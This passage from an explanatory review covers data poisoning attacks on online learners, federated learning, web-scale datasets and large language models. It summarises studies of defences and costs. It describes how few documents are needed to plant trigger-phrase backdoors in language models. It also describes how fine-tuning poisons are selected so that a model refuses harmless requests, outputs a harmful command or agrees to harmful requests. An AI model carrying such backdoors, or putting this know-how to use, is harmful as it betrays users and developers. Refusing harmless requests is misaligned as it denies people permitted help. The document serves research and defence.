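If the operator doesn't limit the size of updates, the greedy attacker can multiply the harmful update by 50, which reduces the model to guessing. Preparation is useful when there is a limit, because the attacker can spread the harm over many normal-looking steps. A very strict limit stops both attacks but also slows ordinary training.

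The effect was much smaller when the attacker altered images instead of updates. Changing the pixels of the trigger batch alone lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. With preparation, the final update lowered it by up to 11.0 points, from 81.2% to 70.1%. The drop reached 12.0 points when Pang and colleagues also increased the momentum of the victim's optimiser, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do. When the attacker altered only ten of the 100 images in each batch, the drop was 6.2 points.

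Preparation adds little computation per batch of images. With ten search steps, crafting a batch took 2.47 seconds, compared with 2.33 seconds for the greedy attack. But the attacker has to craft many more batches, and 1,000 would take about 41 minutes. In the federated simulation, also poisoning the trigger batch reduced the number of preparatory steps. Accuracy fell to 34.4% after 200 steps, compared with 41.7% after 500 steps with a clean trigger batch.

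This attack is still online, but it is not greedy in the usual sense. It also requires some knowledge of future data, since the attacker prepares the model for a particular trigger batch. It would not work the same way against a batch learner that shuffles its data, because the attacker couldn't control which batch comes last.

### Defences and the number of points

How many points an attacker needs depends heavily on which examples the operator accepts. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses this for logistic regression, with an attacker who can insert points anywhere in a known stream. In its very simple attack, the attacker waits until the model has learned from the clean data, then adds points in the direction from the current model to the target. For each point, the attacker solves an equation with one unknown to find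 the length that would move the model exactly to the target. If that length is not permitted, the attacker uses the longest one that is.

This attack needs very little computation, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the number of points in advance. It also avoids the overshooting in the mean-estimation example, because the one-step formula gives the exact distance each new point will move the model.

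If the operator only limits the length of the feature vectors, Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker can get within ε of the target θ_p with about

$$K=C\,\log\frac{\|\theta_p\|}{\varepsilon}$$

points, where C is a constant that depends on the length limit. To get ten times closer, the attacker only has to add a fixed number of extra points. By contrast, the guarantee of Suya and colleagues for batch learners requires more than ten times as many points.

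The one-parameter model behaves similarly. Each example equal to the target that an attacker adds removes a fraction η of the remaining distance. With η = 0.01, it takes about 460 examples to reduce the distance from 1 to 0.01, and another 460 to reduce it to 0.0001. Clean data the model has already seen gives no protection because it doesn't change these numbers, but clean examples that arrive during or after the attack pull the model back.

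A stricter length limit makes C larger but also makes the operator reject more genuine examples. Other filters can make an attack impossible, however many examples the attacker submits. If an annotator labels the attacker's examples, for instance, the attacker may be unable to find any acceptable example that pushes the model toward the target.

The same can happen if the operator rejects examples that are too far from the centre of their class. The simple attack works quickly if the permitted distance is greater than the distance from either class centre to the origin, but it becomes impossible if the limit is small enough. Wang and colleagues assume that the operator calculates the centres from clean data that the attacker can't alter. They suggest that the slab filter, which Koh and colleagues tested on batch learners, may be highly effective overall. They also find that filters work best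 when the classes are well separated and the data has few dimensions.

Collinge and colleagues propose a filter that skips an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. In the test with sixes and nines, this completely prevented the increase in errors and didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. However, the attacker in this test didn't adapt to the filter. An attacker who knows the threshold could choose examples just above it, but Collinge and colleagues expect that this attack would have to be subtler and more persistent. A high threshold would also stop the model from learning about genuine changes in the data.

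Their other defence combines two models, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. The operator continually adjusts each model's weight according to its performance on 200 clean examples. The fast model's weight was 0.92 before the attack and fell to 0.08 during an attack with 17% poison, so the combination then relied mostly on the slow model, which had hardly changed. In the one-parameter model, a single example moves the slow learner only a thousandth as far as the fast one, so an attacker would initially need about 1,000 times as many points to cause the same shift. The slow model would adapt just as slowly to genuine changes in the data.

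These tests cover particular attacks, and an attacker who watches the model can change tactics. *Certification* means proving a limit on the damage any attack of a given kind can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses certification against attackers who adapt while the model is learning.

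## Evidence from deployed systems and large language models

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker has knowledge of the victim that a real attacker may lack. How much a real attacker can find out depends on the kind of system.

### What an online attack needs from its victim

An online attacker needs the current model or a good substitute, such as the simulated victim that Suya and colleagues use against batch learners. To react to the real victim, the attacker also needs repeated chances to add data, and the operator has to retrain often enough for the attacker to see the effect of the most recently added points.

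A good substitute for the real model is enough to save an attacker computation. It also lets the attacker stop at the right number of poisoned points, but only if the simulation is accurate. If it isn't, the attacker will stop too early or too late unless they can check the real model.

The table compares three common settings in general terms.

| Setting | Access to the current model | Chances to add data | Feedback |
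|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or recommender with frequent updates | Usually only through its decisions | Many | Fast but partial |
| Federated learning | Full, for a participating device | One in each round the device joins | Fast |
| Language model pretrained on scraped text | None before release | Before each data collection | After months, if at all |

Federated learning most closely matches the assumptions of an online attack. The server keeps sending the shared model to participating devices, so a dishonest participant doesn't need a substitute model. However, the participant can't see the other devices' data, and the server may not select the same device in every round. A participant may also have little reason to craft poisoning points, since in a simulation by Pang and colleagues, altering the updates that devices send to the server did far more damage than altering training images.

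### Filters, recommenders and chatbots

Spam filters provided an early test of how much feedback helps an attacker. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile, a filter that learns from word frequencies, that were presented at a conference in 2004. Adding random words to spam without any feedback failed. An attack that used feedback on which messages had arrived worked, but it was impractical because finding a small set of useful words took 10,000 messages to a single user. This attack was meant to get spam past the filter rather than corrupt its training, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

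The article also reports that makers of filters like POPFile denied that poisoning worked against their products, while companies that sold other kinds of filters claimed it did.

Modern filters can give an attacker even less feedback. Kaspersky, a security company, describes on its research site Securelist a deployed spam model that attackers can't interact with directly because it is only one component of a larger system. An attacker might find out whether a message arrived, but not how this model scored it. Kaspersky still considers poisoning, which doesn't require direct interaction, far more dangerous than attempts to fool the finished model.

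Recommenders are more open to repeated attempts. F-Secure's *How AI is already being poisoned against you* gives YouTube as an example of a service whose model learns online from how people use it. Any user can therefore supply data repeatedly. However, the recommendations a user sees reveal little about the model's parameters, so an attacker would have to build a substitute model from those recommendations before calculating anything like a loss difference.

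The best-known incident involves Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. According to eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, malicious users manipulated its learning process within 24 hours. They got fast feedback by reading Tay's replies and could send as many messages as they liked. They apparently didn't need an optimisation algorithm, so the incident is evidence for the value of access and feedback but not for any particular way of computing poisoning points.

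Public reports of other incidents are scarce. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, an undated article from the security company WithSecure, lists search engines, recommenders, malware detectors and chatbots among the exposed systems, but says there had been almost no high-profile stories about major poisoning incidents. Attacks may be more common than public reports of them, because operators may not notice an attack or may prefer not to publicise it.

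### Getting data into web-scale datasets

Developers of large models collect much of their training data from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could get data into ten such datasets. Many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. If a domain has expired since the maintainers compiled the list, whoever buys it controls what users download from it.

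Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, this is about 40,000 images, or roughly 0.15 cents each. At that price, an attacker would save little by using a method that needs half as many points. But the attacker couldn't change the captions, while many of the attacks on linear classifiers let the attacker choose both the features and the label.

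This was a feasibility study, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which detect whether an image has changed since the maintainers listed it. They also notified Wikipedia of a separate weakness in how it produces snapshots of its articles.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who can only post public comments. The study simulated the attack on stored web pages rather than live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.13% that a page from Common Crawl, a public web archive, would carry the attacker's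 text into the training data.

Such losses undermine any attack in which the points depend on each other. Even a comment already on a page has only about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. If each comment's chance is independent, two particular comments would both reach it only 0.16% of the time. An online attacker who chose each document assuming the earlier ones were in the training data would nearly always be wrong. An offline attacker who optimised the documents as a set would have the same problem.

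There is now also evidence of poisoned text in real datasets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from a service designed to poison training data. The rest came from tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

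The poisoning service generates new text and code with deliberate errors for every request, but it doesn't choose the errors in response to a particular model. Zhang and colleagues document that such material reaches training datasets, but their main findings don't include any effect on a trained model.

### The number of documents needed to poison a language model

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker who targets pretraining gets feedback only when the developer releases the finished model, and by then the training data is fixed. The developer may use different data and a different architecture for the next model.

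In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the training data. If it did, poisoning the largest models would require enormous amounts of text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. They trained each of these eight configurations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

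Souly and colleagues tried to implant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

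Souly and colleagues tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so their results can't show that the number required is exactly constant. The threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could vary with model size within that range. But the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so a threshold that grew in proportion to clean data would have been easy to detect.

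The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues made each poisoned pretraining document from a fixed template that combined the beginning of an ordinary text with the trigger and randomly generated gibberish. They didn't optimise the documents or use a model to choose them, and no document depended on another. An attacker who can succeed with 250 such documents therefore needs negligible computation to craft them, so the comparison between online and offline attacks isn't relevant here.

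The order in which the model was trained on the poisoned data had some effect. In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. However, the developer chooses this order, and an attacker who publishes documents on the web cannot control it.

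### Why lowering overall quality is different

In the experiments on linear classifiers, the number of poisoning points needed to lower overall accuracy grew in proportion to the size of the clean set. The difference from backdoor attacks probably comes from the attacker's goal. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can fit clean text about as well as one without. In Suya and colleagues' lower bound, this means the clean model's total loss on clean data stays only slightly below the target model's, however much clean data there is. The bound applies to language models only by analogy.

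Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, support this explanation. They compared clean and poisoned language models trained in the same way and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

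where C and a are positive and depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For the same model and training time, a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less damage if the dataset is larger. An attacker with this goal could still benefit from a method that needs fewer points, but Halder and colleagues don't compare ways of choosing them.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and later studies differ on how much of a planted behaviour remains. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a different behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that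 it survived clean post-training more strongly in the larger ones. It survived even though the language model that wrote the poisoned documents had no access to the victim model.

### Selecting examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so an attacker can test many possible choices. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) directly compares sequential and joint selection. The attacker has a pool of 800 or 900 ready-made poisoned examples and may add two to five of them to the training data of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To measure how well a set works, the attacker must fine-tune the model on it and test the result.

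In the sequential method, the attacker tries every example in the pool as the next addition, keeps the best one, and repeats until the set is complete. The attacker never removes an earlier example, so this is an online attack. The joint method, SAILS, learns from test runs to predict how well a whole set will work, then uses these predictions to choose which other sets to test.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded on new inputs containing the trigger. For the sequential method, the number of runs is the pool size times the number of examples.

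| Behaviour the attacker wants | Examples added | Sequential: runs | Sequential: success | Joint: runs | Joint: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 4 | 3,600 | 76% | 1,500 | 72% |
| Output a harmful command | 5 | 4,500 | 97% | 1,500 | 92% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 2 | 1,600 | 61% | 1,500 | 67% |

On average, the sequential method succeeded 78% of the time and the joint method 77%, but the sequential method took more than twice as many runs in total. With 3,000 runs per behaviour, the joint method reached 81%. Muhamed and colleagues report that each run takes about three minutes on an H200 graphics card, so 1,500 runs take about 75 hours and 4,500 take about 225. They estimate that a practical search costs roughly $75 to $150 in cloud computing.

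The sequential method is slow here because the attacker fine-tunes the model once for every candidate, rather than once per point as in the algorithm of Suya and colleagues. Muhamed and colleagues also tested faster scores that estimate each example's effect separately. Even with 1,500 runs to check the highest-scoring sets, the best of these methods averaged only 56%, the same as picking the best of 1,500 random sets.

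The joint method's advantage also depends on the attacker knowing how many examples to add. A sequential search for four examples also produces sets of one, two and three. Producing all four sets with separate joint searches would take 6,000 runs, compared with 3,600 for the sequential search, although an attacker might be able to reuse some of what the joint method has learned.

Both methods require a close copy of the victim's training process. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data but kept the selected examples, the joint method's success rate fell to 0% with the original training procedure. With the more common procedure of training on small random batches, some runs still reached up to 71%. The main comparison used only 100 or 200 clean examples, so the numbers of runs may not apply to normal fine-tuning datasets.

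A short search found no similar comparison for preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, or for continual training on new data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues' *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does not make one; "sequential" in its title refers to successive training stages. They picked the poisoned examples at random and found that splitting a fixed budget between fine-tuning and preference data worked better than using it all in one stage. To do this, an attacker would need access to both datasets but wouldn't have to see the model between the stages.
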